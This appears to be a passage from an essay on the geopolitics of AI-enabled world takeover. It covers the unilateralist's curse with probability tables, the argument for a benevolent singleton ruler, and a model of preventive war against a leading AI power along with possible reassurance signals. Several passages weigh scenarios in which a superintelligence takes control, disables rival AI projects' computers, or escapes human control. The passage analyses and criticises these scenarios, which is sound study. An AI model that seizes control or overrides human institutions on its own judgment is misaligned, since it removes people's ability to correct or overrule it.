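If Sotala is right, the first agent able to take over may be one that is willing to kill. Suppose that a bloodless takeover requires eight times as much capability as a violent one, and that capability doubles every 4.5 months. A ruthless leader could then act 13.5 months before a scrupulous leader with the same technology. Nobody knows the real ratio. But a scrupulous leader might have to wait while ruthless rivals caught up, and might then decide that a few deaths were acceptable to keep a worse ruler out.

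### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone who might act had good intentions, one of them could still make a terrible mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can do something that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, but each has to estimate whether the action would be beneficial. If it would in fact be harmful, it will happen anyway as soon as one member overestimates its value by enough. If each of N members has an independent probability p of making this mistake, then:

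P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of actors | 1% chance of error each | 5% chance of error each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |

If ten well-meaning actors each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. None of them has to be selfish or even optimistic. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

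Only one actor can hold a decisive advantage over all the others, but several companies or states might each be able to start a project that could lead to it. Within the leading project, several people might each have the authority to let the AI act. Any of them might conclude that they had a duty to take control before someone worse did.

Bostrom and colleagues describe how this kind of fear influenced the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realized that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided Germany would probably build such a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's atomic project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after coming to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb.

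The figure of 40 per cent assumes that the actors err independently. If all ten relied on the same intelligence reports or the same AI adviser, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one acted wrongly could be much closer to 5 per cent. Carlsmith similarly argues that copies of one AI model are likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy together, while models from companies with different training methods may differ more.

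Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share and discuss their evidence or, if that is impossible, each could require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, an action's true value and the errors in people's estimates of it both typically lie within about one unit of zero. One person alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1.

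An institution can reverse the curse by requiring several people to agree. If three people must all approve, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful action, the action goes ahead once in 8,000 cases. But any one of them can also block a good action, as permanent members of the Security Council can with their vetoes. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto for this reason, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan partly because it wanted to keep its veto.

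*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle of conformity and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. The objection is strong in ordinary life, where other people can copy a lone innovator's successes and often undo the failures. It is much weaker for a world takeover, because there might be nobody left with the power to undo one.

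### The case for a benevolent ruler

Some people might still want a well-meaning person or AI to take control. Besides ending arms races, Bostrom's singleton could prevent a race to colonize space that would use up shared resources. A good singleton might also be the best protection against a bad one, because it could stop a state, an elite group or an individual from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else.

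The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous the world would be without a ruler. If the risk of human extinction were 0.5 per cent a year, the risk over a century would be about 39 per cent. A ruler who removed that risk would be an improvement if the chance of his rule turning out as badly as extinction were below 39 per cent. The argument looks stronger over a thousand years, when extinction would be almost certain without him. But it assumes that nothing else could reduce the risk, and states might be able to do so by agreement without giving anyone absolute power.

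The ruler might not have to interfere much. One reader of KatjaGrace's post suggests that a superintelligence could let human development continue and step in only to prevent a catastrophe, for instance by disabling a dangerous AI project's computers without hurting the people who worked on it. Another replies that the superintelligence would need strong selfish traits to stay ahead of every later AI. A superintelligence in this role would also have to decide what counted as a catastrophe, and nobody could overrule its decision.

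Good intentions do not guarantee good judgement about such questions. Russell supported preventive war in the 1940s, but by 1958 he was leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament. If he had commanded an irresistible force in 1948 and used it, he would have changed his mind too late for the people he killed. Because other people held the power, he could change his mind without having done any harm.

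Advanced AI could make a mistake like this permanent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss building AI systems that refuse to help one country destroy another and that pass this refusal on to every system they help design. They warn that anyone who learned the method could use it to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. The method would also make AI harder to correct after an accident. A benevolent ruler would face a difficult choice between making his principles permanent, mistakes included, and leaving them open for a worse successor to change.

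He could avoid part of this problem by giving his power away. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a nuclear power develops superintelligence first and uses it to give all people roughly equal influence over the future. Even then, the government would have to decide how to combine the wishes of billions of people who disagree, and give up any means of taking its power back. In another story, rivals catch a state in the middle of a secret project and force it to join an international one. The outcome is similar, but it depends on the rivals' strength rather than on the state's generosity.

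### Why rivals might attack a well-meaning leader

Other countries cannot see the leading country's intentions, so they may attack it out of fear even if it means no harm. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might prevent such an attack if it were about to gain a large lead in AI. They are not sure that AI could ever let the United States "trample" a major rival, by which they mean threaten its survival, but a rival may attack if it believes this is possible.

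In their model, a preventive war costs the rival c and being trampled costs it a larger amount, V. If the rival thinks there is a probability t that it will be trampled, and it wants to minimize its expected losses, it attacks when:

t > c / V

Suppose that war would be a fifth as bad for the rival as being trampled, so it attacks if t is above 20 per cent. The rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 40 per cent chance that it would use it for trampling. Multiplying these gives a t of 10 per cent, so the rival waits. If a technical breakthrough convinces the rival of the first two, t rises to 40 per cent and it attacks, although its opinion of American intentions has not changed. To prevent the war, the United States would have to persuade the rival that trampling was half as likely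 as it had thought. Fear of nuclear war would make the rival more patient, because it brings c closer to V.

It is hard for a country to reassure others about how it would use power gained from AI. A country that keeps its promises today may not keep them once AI has made it far stronger and it no longer needs other countries' good opinion. Its aims may also change if new leaders take office or power corrupts the current ones. Patell and Guest compare several signals that might help.

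| Signal | How it might reassure rivals | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise not to trample others | Breaking it would damage the country's reputation | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
| A large sacrifice now, whatever happens later | It suggests that the country is serious | An aggressive country would make the sacrifice too |
| Valuable assets in another country's hands | The country loses them if it attacks | World domination may be worth more, or it may seize them back |
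| AI that refuses to help with trampling | It takes away one means of attack | Rivals cannot easily check it or rule out a secret system |
| Weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | The country cannot use them to strike first | Someone may fool the sensors, or build other weapons |

The second signal fails because an aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one does. It hopes to dominate everyone afterwards, so it will make any sacrifice that a peaceful country would make, and rivals learn nothing from the sacrifice. A penalty that applies only if the country attacks is more promising. In the model, such a penalty can keep the peace if it is at least as large as an aggressive country's gain from domination. Rivals then do not need to know whether the country is aggressive, because it would hold back in either case.

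Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could create such a penalty by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They admit that this is far outside normal policy and the United States would be very unlikely to agree today. More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Even these could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close.

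No single measure is likely to be enough. Patell and Guest think that reassuring rivals might require technical breakthroughs as well as a great political effort if those rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to trample them. They are more hopeful if rivals remain unsure, because several modest signals together might then reduce the rivals' fear enough to prevent a war. In the example above, reassurance works best before the breakthrough, while the rival still doubts that a decisive advantage is possible.

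A rival that fully trusted the American government could still have a reason to attack. Delaney points out that if the United States lost control of a superintelligence, the result would be no better for China than American domination. If China put the chance of such an accident at 25 per cent, that alone would exceed the 20 per cent threshold in the example. China would need evidence that the Americans could control their AI, since a promise of good behaviour would not reduce this fear.
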